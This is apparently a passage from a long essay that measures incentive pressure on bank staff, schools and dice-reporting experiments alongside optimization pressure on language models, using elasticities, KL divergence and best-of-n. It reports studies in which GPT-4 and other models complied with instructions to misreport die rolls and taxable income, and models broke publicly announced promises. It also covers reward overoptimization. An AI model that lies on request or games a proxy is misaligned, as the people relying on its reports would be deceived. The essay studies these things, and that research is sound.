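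A bank also partly chooses its elasticity. In the earlier example of two branches, when the payment per account doubles, the rate of unauthorized accounts has an elasticity of 1.9 at the unsupervised branch. At the supervised branch, the elasticity is about 0.6 if supervision makes it harder to change behaviour, and about 2.0 if supervision works like an expected fine. The staff at both branches could be the same kind of people, so an elasticity of 0.6 wouldn't show that the supervised staff are more honest or less interested in money.

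For trained models, the training method can have an even larger effect. The elasticity of 1 for an ideal model assumes a fixed KL penalty. Without the penalty, Adam cancels almost any rescaling of the reward, so the elasticity is close to 0. The same model trained against the same proxy could therefore have an elasticity of 1 with the penalty and near 0 without it, and the run without it might well move further from the baseline.

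### An elasticity for AI agents

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that work for the same user over weeks or months. Su defines an incentive's elasticity as the percentage change in return on investment for each 1 percent change in the incentive, with everything else fixed. This return is the value of the tasks the agent completes, divided by the cost of the resources it uses. Su requires a controlled change to one incentive, because in ordinary use an agent may receive more resources when its tasks are harder.

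To test whether real models respond, Su ran 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and answering questions about documents, under four conditions, for 240 runs. Half the runs included a message that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. Separately, half the runs used DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model with a fixed thinking budget and one attempt. The other half sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a larger budget, and allowed a second attempt at any task that failed an outside check.

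| Resources | Success with neutral wording | Success with incentive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Expanded | 100% | 100% |

The extra resources had a detectable effect (p = 0.032 with neutral wording and 0.008 with incentive wording), but the wording did not (p = 0.62 with fixed resources).

The result for wording is weaker than it looks. With fixed resources, the two conditions differ by two tasks out of 60. According to Su, only the 15 scheduling tasks were hard enough to leave room for improvement, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The message also promised a payment that Su had no way to make, so the result is little evidence of how a model would respond to actual payment.

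The result for resources is solid, but it doesn't concern the kind of incentives that matter for gaming. A stronger model, more time to think and a second attempt increase what an agent can do. The equivalent at a bank would be giving difficult customers to a more experienced colleague rather than raising anyone's bonus.

Even the sign of this effect depends on which outcome we measure. With neutral wording, the extra resources made the runs 4.8 times as expensive. The elasticity of success with respect to cost is 0.07, but the elasticity of return on investment is −0.9, because the return fell from 6.64 to 1.62.

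Su also reports a table of elasticities for individual incentives, which come from a simulator with a programmed response to pay, not from the runs with real models. The largest is for "authority", a rating from 0 (the agent may only read files) to 4 (it may spend money or sign documents). Lowering the average rating from 3.64 to 1 reduced the return by 75 percent, which gives an elasticity of 1.03. But these ratings only rank permissions. If we number the same five levels from 1 to 5, the average falls from 4.64 to 2, which is a smaller percentage change, and the elasticity becomes 1.31.

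The simulated bonus had an elasticity of 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Su recommends removing incentives with zero elasticity instead of adjusting them. This could be a mistake, because in the Red Cross groups a tenfold change in the donation made almost no difference, but removing the donation would probably have lowered the score by about 390 points, or a fifth.

### How strong is natural selection?

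Evolutionary biologists have faced the same choice of standard. An individual's *relative fitness* is its survival or reproduction compared with the average. Biologists measure selection on a trait, such as body length, by how steeply relative fitness rises or falls with the trait. This slope has units, such as "per centimetre" or "per gram", so they can't directly compare slopes for different traits. They can remove the units by multiplying the slope by the trait's standard deviation, which gives the change in relative fitness per standard deviation of the trait, or by the trait's mean, which gives an elasticity.

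Hereford, Hansen and Houle (2004), in *Comparing Strengths of Directional Selection*, used 38 field studies to calculate selection gradients standardized by the trait's standard deviation and by its mean, the second of which is an elasticity. For estimates that controlled for other traits, the median was 0.09 by the standard deviation and 0.54 by the mean. An earlier review by Kingsolver and colleagues had found a median of 0.16 by the standard deviation and concluded that selection was generally weak. Hereford and colleagues concluded that it was very strong. They point out that fitness has an elasticity of exactly 1 with respect to itself, so selection on the median trait was about half as strong as selection on fitness. Differences between the samples don't explain the disagreement, because selection was weaker in Hereford and colleagues' sample when measured by the standard deviation,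 as in the earlier review.

Hereford and colleagues doubted that their estimates were typical of all traits. Random error inflates the typical absolute value of an estimate, and a partial correction lowered the median elasticity to 0.31. Even so, they found it very hard to see how a population could sustain selection this strong on even 50 traits at once. Biologists may have chosen to study traits under unusually strong selection, or to publish the most striking results.

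The choice of standard can also change which of two traits is under stronger selection. Suppose one trait has an elasticity of 1 and a standard deviation equal to 5 percent of its mean, while another has an elasticity of 0.4 and a standard deviation equal to half its mean. Standardizing by the standard deviation instead gives values of 0.05 and 0.2, which reverses the order. Such reversals are not typical, since the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.87 across Hereford and colleagues' 340 estimates.

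Matsumura, Arlinghaus and Dieckmann (2012), in *Standardizing selection strengths to study selection in the wild*, defend standardizing by the mean with an example about fish. Zebrafish average 5 centimetres in length and white sturgeon 500. If fitness rises by 0.01 for each extra centimetre in both species, a zebrafish 20 percent longer than average is 1 percent fitter, while a sturgeon 20 percent longer than average is twice as fit. The elasticities, 0.05 and 5, reflect this difference, but the slopes are identical. Matsumura and colleagues also object that standardizing by the standard deviation mixes the strength of selection with the variability of the population.

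The same objection applies to bonuses. Suppose bankers at two branches average nine sales a day, with a standard deviation of one sale at the first branch and three at the second. Both branches pay the same bonus, which multiplies the relative probability of a day's sales total by e^0.1 for each extra sale. The push is 0.9 at both branches when standardized by the mean, but 0.1 at the first and 0.3 at the second when standardized by the standard deviation. Under the KL rule with normally distributed sales, behaviour shifts by 0.005 nats at the first branch and 0.045 nats at the second. Standardizing by the mean describes the bonus scheme better, while standardizing by the standard deviation better predicts how far behaviour will move. The ratio σ/β from the previous section is a measure of the second type.

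The standard deviation has another advantage for models. Matsumura and colleagues explain that it became popular through animal and plant breeding, where breeders often keep only the individuals above some threshold. If they always keep the same share of a population, selection measured in standard deviations is the same however variable the trait is. Best-of-n works similarly, since a given n raises any normally distributed proxy by the same number of standard deviations.

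The mean, by contrast, works only for traits with a natural zero, as Matsumura and colleagues note. They add that shares are awkward because a share and its complement have different elasticities. Reward scores have no natural zero, so only the standard deviation can be used for both people and models. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, the 10-cent bonus raised the average score by 43 percent, or by about 0.9 standard deviations if we use the standard deviation of 740 points from their pilot study. We can express a change in a reward model's scores in standard deviations, but not as a meaningful percentage.

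## Are rankings of pressure enough?

A ranking might be a safer basis for comparing people with models than a gain measured in standard deviations, because it requires only that scores have an order, not that the distances between them are meaningful. Researchers have ranked pressures by asking which of two school systems puts more pressure on its teachers. They have also ranked outcomes by asking what share of all possible results would have been at least as good as the actual one.

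### Rating 25 states in pairs

By the early 2000s, many US states tied rewards and penalties for schools, teachers and pupils to test scores. States differed in what their laws allowed and in how strictly those laws were enforced. In *High-Stakes Testing and Student Achievement*, Nichols, Glass and Berliner (2006) tried to measure both with an Accountability Pressure Rating for 25 states.

They first compiled a portfolio on each state, with an essay on its testing system, a worksheet on its sanctions and rewards, and a selection of newspaper articles to show how the laws worked in practice. According to the Texas essay, state law provided for cash awards to successful schools, but nobody had funded them for years, and schools cared most about the public label the state gave them. A count of legal provisions would include the awards but would not show how much the label mattered.

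The 25 states form 300 pairs. About 250 judges, mostly graduate students in education, made 346 comparisons. For each comparison, a judge spent one to three hours reading two portfolios, then decided which state exerted more pressure and by how much, on a scale from −4 to +4.

The method comes from the *law of comparative judgment*, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in the 1920s. In its original form, judges only choose between two items. The law assumes that a portfolio leaves a slightly different impression each time someone reads it, and that these impressions are normally distributed around the state's position on the scale. In the simplest version, the share of judges who pick state i over state j is

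P(i over j) = Φ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two positions and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If judges split evenly, the states are at the same point. If 84 percent pick the same state, the gap is 1, and if 98 percent do, it is about 2. Disagreement among judges thus turns plain choices into distances. If the judges are unanimous, the formula gives no finite distance.

Thurstone's version needs many judges for every pair. Nichols and colleagues had little more than one judge per pair, so they used the judges' estimates of distance and looked for the 25 positions that fit those estimates with the smallest squared error. When every pair has an estimate, the best position for a state is its average distance from all the states, counting its distance from itself as zero.

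Suppose judges place A 1 point above B, B 2 points above C, and A 4 points above C. These estimates are inconsistent, because 1 and 2 don't add up to 4. Averaging puts A at 1.67, B at 0.33 and C at −2. The gaps become 1.33, 2.33 and 3.67, which do add up.

The fit determines only the differences between positions, so the zero point is arbitrary. The published ratings run from 0.54 for Kentucky to 4.78 for Texas, but this doesn't mean Texas applied nine times as much pressure. The differences are also uncertain, since most judges saw only one pair and one judge's 3 may have been another's 2.

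### Pressure and test scores

Nichols and colleagues compared the rating with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a nationwide test separate from the state tests that carried the rewards and penalties. If a state's own test is the proxy, NAEP can stand in for the true objective.

| Gain in eighth-grade maths, 1996–2000 | Correlation with pressure | Correlation adjusted for excluded pupils |
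|---|---|---|
| Share of pupils reaching the basic level | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Average score | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The adjustment accounts for pupils whom schools excluded from the test because of a disability or limited English. It nearly eliminates the first correlation but barely changes the second. Both results can hold only if exclusion rates tracked the share at the basic level much more closely than they tracked the average score, so the figure of 0.03 is weak evidence that the gains were an artefact.

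Nichols and colleagues had one expert rate the pressure on each state for every year from 1985 to 2004, because a single rating can't show whether pressure came before the gains. They then correlated changes in pressure with later changes in NAEP scores. Of 39 correlations for separate ethnic groups, 35 averaged 0.05 and varied about as much as chance would produce with 25 states. The four largest, from 0.37 to 0.73, were all for fourth-grade maths. They conclude that pressure may raise scores in primary arithmetic, where drill helps most, but not in reading.

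The clustering in one subject and grade is suggestive, but it was noticed only after all 39 correlations had been calculated. Increases in pressure in the late 1990s correlated with later fourth-grade gains at 0.37 for African American pupils, 0.42 for Hispanic pupils and 0.73 for white pupils, but at only 0.14 for all pupils together.

The yearly ratings also need to give more than a ranking. To correlate changes, we have to treat a step from 1 to 2 as equal to a step from 4 to 5, and we have to know when each step happened. In a check on five states, two raters agreed that North Carolina ended at 5, but one saw pressure begin in 1990 and rise gradually, while the other saw none until 1996 and then a jump to 4.

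### A different index of the same laws

In *Does external accountability affect student outcomes?*, Loeb and Carnoy (2004) scored all 50 states on an index from 0 to 5. To receive a 5, a state had to test pupils in several grades, reward or sanction schools according to the scores, and require a test for high-school graduation. Four states received two alternative scores each because their classification was ambiguous.

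| State | Accountability Pressure Rating | Loeb and Carnoy's index |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4.78 | 5 |
| New York | 4.08 | 5 or 2 |
| Tennessee | 3.50 | 1.5 |
| Maryland | 2.82 | 4 or 5 |
| Kentucky | 0.54 | 4 |

Kentucky is the lowest of the 25 states on one scale and among the highest on the other. Two experts who read all the portfolios placed it in the middle. Across the 25 states, the correlation between the rating and the index is 0.53 or 0.45, depending on which alternative scores we use. The rating correlates better with the two experts' placements, at 0.68 and 0.63, but the experts had read the same portfolios as the judges.

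Loeb and Carnoy found significantly larger gains in eighth-grade maths in states with strong accountability. When Nichols and colleagues used their own rating in a similar analysis, its effect had the same sign but was not significant (p = 0.20). The change of rating is only one possible reason for the difference, because they also had half as many states, used twelve explanatory variables for 25 data points, and did not have Loeb and Carnoy's exact data.

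The two studies differ more clearly on whether pupils stayed in school. Loeb and Carnoy found no significant link between accountability and high-school completion. The pressure rating correlated negatively with progress from tenth to twelfth grade in every period, with correlations between −0.33 and −0.51. These figures are based on enrolment counts, so they are also affected by families moving.

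Later work has not settled on an index. *Are More Stringent NCLB State Accountability Systems Associated with Better Student Outcomes?* rates states under the federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 by features such as the difficulty of their standards and their rules on retesting. Its results were inconsistent across grades and subjects. The education advocacy group EdTrust quotes a later report by Carnoy that again links strong accountability to better eighth-grade maths scores, but comments that the definition of "strong" is open to debate.

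Texas ranks high on both older scales, and either is adequate for a claim about Texas and Wyoming. A claim about the states in between, or about how steeply scores rise with pressure, depends on which scale we choose.

The newspaper articles in the portfolios create another difficulty for research on gaming. If strong pressure leads teachers to cheat and local papers report it, judges who read those reports will rate the pressure higher. The rating would then correlate with cheating partly because it was based on reports of cheating. Nichols and colleagues warn that newspapers favour negative stories, and that Massachusetts had far more press coverage of the subject than Maine.

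### Could judges compare a training run with a bonus scheme?

We could write one portfolio on the Wells Fargo bonus scheme, with its payouts, daily goals and dismissals, and another on a training run, with its reward model, penalty and number of steps. Judges could say which process applied more pressure. With enough portfolios of both types, the calculation would place them all on one scale whatever the judges answered, because least squares finds the best-fitting positions for any set of answers.

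The scale would record what judges believe about pressure. That is defensible for schools, because 73 percent of the comparisons came from people who had taught and could imagine working under each system. Nobody has a similar basis for judging 600 rounds of reinforcement learning. A judge might be impressed by the number of rounds, but the same number can change a model a lot or hardly at all.

Checking the answers for consistency wouldn't reveal the most likely error, a prejudice about machines that the judges share. Suppose judges compare schemes with schemes and runs with runs accurately, but overrate every run by 3 points when they compare it with a scheme. The calculation would move all the runs up by 3 points and fit the answers perfectly, just as it would if the runs were really under that much more pressure. Comparisons within each domain can't correct the error, because they contain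 no information about how the domains relate.

Thurstone's original version has a form of the same problem. If every judge says every run pushes harder than every scheme, the data determine the order of the two groups but put no upper limit on the gap between them.

To show that such a scale measures more than opinion, we would have to use it to predict results that the judges hadn't seen. For example, we could estimate how gaming depends on the rating in some schemes and runs, then test that estimate on others. The portfolios would have to leave out any evidence of gaming.

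### Percentiles within each domain

Percentiles avoid direct comparisons between domains. We rank each bonus among the bonuses in one collection of studies, and each run's KL divergence among the runs in another collection. We then match bonuses and runs at the same percentile, such as the 90th.

This assumes that the two collections cover the same range of pressure. If all the banks applied weak pressure and all the laboratories applied strong pressure, the percentiles would still match. An $800 payout is the largest of the three Wells Fargo payouts quoted earlier, but it could be near the bottom in a study of investment banks. Adding those banks would lower its percentile without changing anything for the staff who received it.

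Percentiles also remove the shape of a curve, because they replace the distance between two pressures with the number of studies that happen to lie between them. Suppose two laboratories each test five values of n, using the same model and the same proxy, and both sets of results follow the made-up best-of-n curve used earlier, which peaks at n = 1,400.

| Percentile | n at laboratory A | Gain at A | n at laboratory B | Gain at B |
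|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.40 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.67 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 75 | 6 | 0.8 | 24 million | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 0 |

Laboratory A finds that the gold score rises throughout and speeds up at the end. At Laboratory B, the score rises to a peak at the median and then falls symmetrically. The rank correlation between n and the gain is 1 at A and 0 at B, so even the overall direction differs. If two laboratories with identical models can disagree this much, we can learn very little from a difference between a bank's percentile curve and a laboratory's.

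*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies percentiles to results. It considers all the models that a training procedure might produce, keeps only those whose proxy score is in the top share α, and describes pressure as increasing as α shrinks towards zero. The meaning of a percentile again depends on the reference population, which Maier and colleagues note varies with the algorithm, its settings, the stopping rule and the model's architecture. The top 1 percent from a weak procedure may therefore score below the average from a strong one.

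### Ranking the outcomes

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power is also a percentile of results, on a logarithmic scale. For an outcome x, it equals

−ln P(an outcome at least as good as x)

where the probability describes what would happen without optimization. An outcome in the top 1 percent scores ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and each further factor of ten in rarity adds 2.3. The original essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*, uses base-two logarithms and so gives the answer in bits.

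For best-of-n, we can calculate the average exactly. If a share u of the baseline's answers score below a given answer, its optimization power is −ln(1 − u). For a single random answer, this quantity follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, like the lifetime of a light bulb that never wears out but may fail at any moment. The best of n answers corresponds to the last of n bulbs to fail. With n bulbs burning, the first failure comes after 1/n on average, the next after a further 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last bulb, which takes 1. The average optimization power is therefore

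1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

| n | Average optimization power (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 1.40 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 5.91 | 1.58 |

The two scales have different zero points. Taking a single answer involves no selection, so its KL divergence is zero, but its optimization power is 1 nat on average because even a random answer outranks some others. If we subtract this 1 nat from every optimization power value, the remaining difference between the scales grows from 0 to about 0.58 nats as n increases, so it is almost constant for large searches.

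We can't say how many times more pressure one search applied than another until we choose a measure and its zero point. Going from best-of-10 to best-of-1,000 multiplies the KL divergence by 4.2 but the average optimization power by only 2.6, or by 3.4 if we first subtract the average for a single random draw.

The scales differ more for reinforcement learning. The run in the earlier example moved 10 nats and raised a normally distributed proxy score by 2 standard deviations. If the spread of scores stays the same, its average optimization power is about 4.2 nats. The ideal tilted policy gets the same gain, and the same 4.2 nats, from a KL divergence of only 2 nats. Yudkowsky's measure is therefore unaffected by movement that doesn't change the score, so one of the two reasons Gao and colleagues gave against comparing methods by KL doesn't apply to it. But it measures only the result, and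 two processes with the same result may have applied very different amounts of pressure.

### Power and effort

In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader objected that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials. A banker who reaches the top 0.1 percent of sales figures through one lucky meeting gets the same 6.9 nats as one who gets there after a thousand calls. Another commenter distinguished power, meaning what a process achieves, from effort, "which we sometimes call pressure", and argued that effort depends on how the search works.

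Yudkowsky accepted the distinction in reply to a similar comment. How much effort a problem takes depends on who is solving it, since a problem that is hard for one mind can be routine for another, and the measure isn't meant to capture that. The same essay notes that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, made one large effort, while the program had to search again in every game. The objection doesn't defeat the proposal as a measure of achievement, but pressure on staff is much closer to what the commenters called effort.

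Another comment compares the measure to a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one by chance alone. Suppose we know that any optimizer in some setting would reach at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence that no optimizer was present, even though chance alone would do as well only once in 1,024 attempts. To infer an optimizer from a rare result, we also need to know what results an optimizer would produce.

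### How much better, and compared with what?

A ranking doesn't record how much better one outcome is than another. Imagine four possible results for a bank branch, ranked from best to worst. Under one scheme, half the branches get the best result and half get the third best. Under another, 99 percent get the second best and 1 percent get the worst. If the third result is bankruptcy and the top two are almost equal, nearly any owner would prefer the second scheme. The ranks leave out the sizes of these gaps, and Yudkowsky's measure could put either scheme first, depending on how common each result was at baseline.

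| Baseline chances, best to worst | Half best, half third | 99% second, 1% worst |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.84 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 40%, 10%, 40%, 10% | 0.51 nats | 0.69 nats |

One could argue that optimization needs only an ordering of outcomes. A decision-maker choosing between gambles has to know how much better each outcome is, but natural selection doesn't choose between gambles, and we can still say that it moves a population up an ordering. This argument works for best-of-n, which uses only ranks. But reinforcement learning responds to the size of the reward, which ranks discard. Ranks also record the true objective poorly, because they can't distinguish a slight decline from a disaster.

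A measure that includes how much better one outcome is than another again depends on the units of value. For example, if we treat e^value as a relative probability, each extra unit of value counts as one nat, so switching from dollars to cents would make every branch's optimization a hundred times as large.

Alternatively, we could measure pressure by the share of the baseline's expected value that comes from results at least as good as the one achieved, counting value from the worst outcome. This share doesn't depend on the currency. Suppose a branch is equally likely to earn 0, 1 or 10 million dollars, and it earns 10 million. The pressure is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, by rank, but only ln 1.1, or 0.10 nats, by value, because that outcome contributes ten-elevenths of the expected value. Adding a billion-dollar loss with probability zero to the list of outcomes raises the value measure to 1.09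 nats, because the other outcomes are now almost equally far above the worst one.

The baseline probabilities should describe what would happen without the process. This answers the other main objection, that optimization seems to vanish as knowledge grows because someone who understands a process completely can predict its result and won't be surprised by it. Learning how a bonus scheme works doesn't change what staff would do without one. In principle, a controlled experiment can supply the baseline, which is easier to do for our two cases than for natural selection. A laboratory can keep sampling from the untrained model, and a bank can leave some branches without the bonus.

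Sample size limits what such an experiment can show. To find that a result is in the top 1 in 60,000, a laboratory needs several times that many baseline answers, but it can generate them. A bank with 100 branches that pay no bonus can't directly observe anything rarer than 1 in 100, or 4.6 nats. To estimate anything rarer, it has to assume a shape for the tail of the distribution, which requires the distances between outcomes that the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

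## Can gaming by people be measured in nats or in best-of-n?

A bank that wants to know how far a bonus has shifted its staff's reports has to estimate what they would have reported without it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by paying people to report something whose honest distribution is known, such as the roll of a die.

*Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) introduced the design. Each participant rolls a die in private and is paid according to the number they report. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but a large group of honest people would report each number about equally often, so an excess of well-paid numbers means that some people lied. In the baseline experiment, 35 percent of people reported the number that paid most and 27 percent the number that paid second most. Even with the other four numbers grouped together, that is a shift of 0.18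 nats from honest reporting.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 papers that used this design or a similar one, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. Some experiments used dice and others coins, so the analysis puts every report on a scale from −1 for the worst-paid outcome to +1 for the best-paid, with 0 for the average pay of an honest group. On a die where a 6 pays most, 1 to 6 become −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The average report was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

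### From reports to nats

An honest group rolling a fair die reports each number with probability 1/6. If everyone reports a 6, the KL divergence from honest reporting is ln 6, or 1.79 nats, the most that any pattern of lying about a single roll can produce. For comparison, suppose everyone rolls two or three times and reports the highest number.

| Behaviour | Average standardized report | KL (nats) | Share reporting a 6 |
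|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| Smallest shift that gives the observed average | 0.234 | 0.06 | 26% |
| Best of two rolls | 0.39 | 0.18 | 31% |
| Best of three rolls | 0.58 | 0.42 | 42% |
| Everyone reports a 6 | 1 | 1.79 | 100% |

The second row uses the tilted distribution, and the true divergence could be larger. If 23.4 percent of people always reported a 6 and the rest were honest, the average would also be 0.234, but the divergence would be 0.11 nats. If 60 percent of people reported the better of two rolls, the average would be almost the same and the divergence would be 0.06 nats.

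The first explanation predicts that 13 percent of people report a 5, fewer than in an honest group, and the second predicts 22 percent. Abeler and colleagues found that people reported the second-best number more than one time in six in almost every experiment, so the first explanation is incomplete, and some people lie without reporting the best number.

The standardized report and the KL divergence are not interchangeable. For a die, an average standardized report of 0.234 is 23 percent of the largest possible gain but requires only about 3 percent of the largest possible divergence. With a coin, the same average means that 62 percent of people report the winning side, a divergence of 0.03 nats, or about half the minimum for a die. Small samples also inflate the measured divergence. If a hundred people reported their die rolls honestly, their reports would still show a divergence of about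 0.025 nats on average, because some numbers come up more often than others by chance.

### More money, same reports

The amount people could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50. Reports did not change over this 500-fold range, so their elasticity with respect to the stakes was about zero. They also did not change when people made up to 60 reports in a row.

This is a serious problem for any conversion from dollars to nats. If people weighed money against a fixed penalty per nat, and a small stake produced an average of 0.234, then a stake ten times as large should produce an average of 0.94. The simple model that Abeler and colleagues fitted to their data may explain why it doesn't. In the model, lying carries one penalty that is proportional to the money gained by lying, and another that depends on how likely the person is to have lied, given the report. The first penalty grows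 with the payment, so it offsets some of the added incentive to lie.

Changing the baseline had a much larger effect than changing the money. In an experiment with two outcomes, Abeler and colleagues raised the probability of drawing the better-paid one from 10 to 60 percent. They estimate that this increased the share of people who lied after drawing the other outcome by almost 30 percentage points. They attribute the increase to reputation, since reporting the better-paid outcome looks less suspicious when more people draw it.

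The KL rule predicts a similar rise, although it does not include reputation. If an incentive doubles the odds of the better-paid report, 9 percent of people with the worse draw should lie at the lower probability and 38 percent at the higher one. The rule is therefore consistent with how people respond to the baseline, but it predicts their response to money badly.

### Keeping the best of three rolls

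People sometimes seem to carry out best-of-n themselves. In experiments by Shaul Shalvi and colleagues (*Justified ethicality*, 2011), participants could roll a die under a cup three times, supposedly to check that it was fair, but only the first roll counted. Participants appeared to report the highest of the three. They lied less when they could see only one roll.

For a die, best-of-three gives a divergence of 0.42 nats, slightly below the 0.43 from the standard formula because rolls can tie. The process also resembles best-of-n in a language model. The die supplies the candidates, the payment ranks them, and people report the highest-paying one that came up. Someone who rolls 1, 2 and 4 reports a 4, although a 6 would pay more and nobody could disprove it.

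Shalvi and colleagues couldn't see the rolls, so they infer this from the distribution of reports. The inference is reasonable because other kinds of lying would produce different distributions. If 58 percent of people always reported a 6 and the rest were honest, the average would match best-of-three, but 65 percent of reports would be 6s, compared with 42 percent under best-of-three.

They also found that seeing a high number on a roll that didn't count made lying about it seem less unethical. An extra roll therefore gives a person both another candidate and an excuse, while an extra sample gives a language model only another candidate. Two groups might have reached the same n and the same 0.42 nats for different reasons, and people might stop lying if the rolls no longer gave them an excuse.

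Conversely, we can assign an n to people who rolled only once. If we allow a fractional n in the formula for the highest roll, their average report of 0.234 corresponds to about best-of-1.5. This n only describes the average and doesn't mean that people imagined an extra half roll.

### The same task for people and language models

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave the same reporting task to people and to language models. They asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls, and paid each writer one cent per point. Another 975 people and GPT-4 then acted as agents. When the writer wanted a 6 every time, people complied about 40 percent of the time and GPT-4 about 95 percent. They later tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which complied 79 to 98 percent of the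 time.

This looks like the shared bath that early thermometer makers had. Both kinds of agent received the same instructions and could give the same answers, and neither knew whether the instructions were written for a person or a machine. But the die-roll results can't be converted into nats as before, because all participants saw the same ten rolls: 6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 3. An honest agent has only one possible report. Any lie has zero probability under the honest baseline, so lying makes the KL divergence from that baseline infinite.

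We could make the figure finite by assuming that honest agents mistakenly report a 6 one time in a thousand when they roll another number. Ten 6s would then include eight false reports, each worth 6.9 nats, for a total of 55. With one mistake in a million, the total is 111 nats. If each agent had rolled fresh dice and we compared only the reports with chance, ten 6s would be worth 17.9 nats. So the same behaviour has at least three values, depending on what we know about the rolls and how careful we think honest people are.

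A second experiment gives a more usable baseline. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then wrote instructions for reporting this income. The income was subject to a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Köbis and colleagues classed a report as honest if it declared all the income, full cheating if it declared none, and partial cheating otherwise.

| Request | Agent | Honest | Partial cheating | Full cheating |
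|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Person | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| Honesty | Model | 94% | 4% | 1% |
| Full cheating | Person | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Full cheating | Model | 35% | 4% | 61% |

We can treat each agent's response to a request for honesty as its baseline, although it includes a little misreporting. Asking for full cheating instead moved people by about 1.1 nats and models by about 2.2. Because the 1 percent figures are rounded, the values could be from 0.9 to 1.2 for people and from 1.9 to 2.6 for models. The models moved further even allowing for rounding, although both groups remained fully honest in 35 percent of cases.

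These figures put movement on a shared scale for one task and one way of grouping the answers, but they don't provide a shared scale for pressure. People could earn up to a dollar by matching what the writer wanted, while the models received only a prompt, and the same text may push a person and a model very differently. Nobody trained the models on this task or selected among their answers by score, so the 2.2 nats can't be read as a point on an overoptimization curve.

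Wording also strongly affected the models. Ending the instructions with a sentence that prohibited misreporting reduced compliance with requests to cheat more than any other message Köbis and colleagues tried. In the die-roll task, it made all four models mostly refuse to cheat.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5, in games where a model publicly announces an action and then chooses what to do. Broken promises are easy to identify, but the honest baseline again has none, so any lie makes the divergence infinite. The published lying rates also come from majority votes over five runs per scenario. A model that broke its promise 30 percent of the time in every scenario would have a majority-vote rate of only about 16 percent.

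To compare pressure, an experimenter could give each person and each model fresh random rolls to report, then vary the bonuses paid to people and the penalties used to train the models. The two sets of reports would share a baseline, but we would still have to find out whether equal shifts from it led to equal harm.

### How small ordinary effects are

For incentives outside dice experiments, researchers often publish the effect in standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normal, we can use the bound σ√(2K) to convert such an effect into a minimum number of nats by squaring it and halving the result. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations, which Köbis and colleagues call a small effect, needs at least 0.02 nats.

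That corresponds to about best-of-1.2. A worker could achieve the gain by doing about one task in three twice and keeping the better result, because the better of two draws from a normal distribution averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean.

| Gain (standard deviations) | Minimum KL (nats) | Approximate n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 60,000 |

The middle row is the effect of the 10-cent bonus in DellaVigna and Pope's typing experiment. The last row is the distance OpenAI's models typically moved before the true objective began to fall. To move that far, the average banker would have to reach a level that only about four in a million bankers reached before.

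So even if we accept KL as the common scale, most human results lie near zero, where Gao and colleagues think their reinforcement-learning equation fails. A bank's curve that rises steadily up to 0.4 nats would not show that people resist overoptimization better than models do, because it would stop far below the KL values at which the models' gold scores fell.

These conversions are also only minimums, because a published effect contains no trace of changes in behaviour that leave the score alone.

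### One worker or a thousand?

The 0.02 nats is for one worker. If a bank's 1,000 workers act independently and each move by 0.02 nats, the bank moves by 20 nats, twice as far as the models in the last row. KL divergence adds across independent workers because their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum.

Both figures are correct. Suppose each worker's sales rise by 0.2 standard deviations. The total rises by 1,000 times as much, but its standard deviation is only about 32 times that of one worker, because good and bad luck partly cancel. The total therefore rises by 6.3 of its own standard deviations, the most the bound allows for 20 nats. To achieve this with best-of-n, we would have to run the whole bank about 1.3 billion times and keep the best result, or apply best-of-1.2 to each worker separately.

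Language models have the same problem. They write answers in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token, given the text so far, so a shift of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 500-token answer. Experimenters usually report the total for the whole answer, so a model that writes longer answers can show a higher divergence without changing more at each token.

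Sample counts also depend on whether the system selects complete answers or parts of them. A system can generate several versions of each block of text, keep the best one and continue from there. If an answer has ten blocks and the system picks the best of four versions each time, the answer can shift by up to 6.4 nats. Choosing among complete answers would take an n of about 1,600 to allow the same shift. The saving in samples needed to reach a given score is smaller than this suggests, since a block may look good but lead to a poor answer. Beirami and colleagues put the typical saving at a factor of ten for similar reward and KL.

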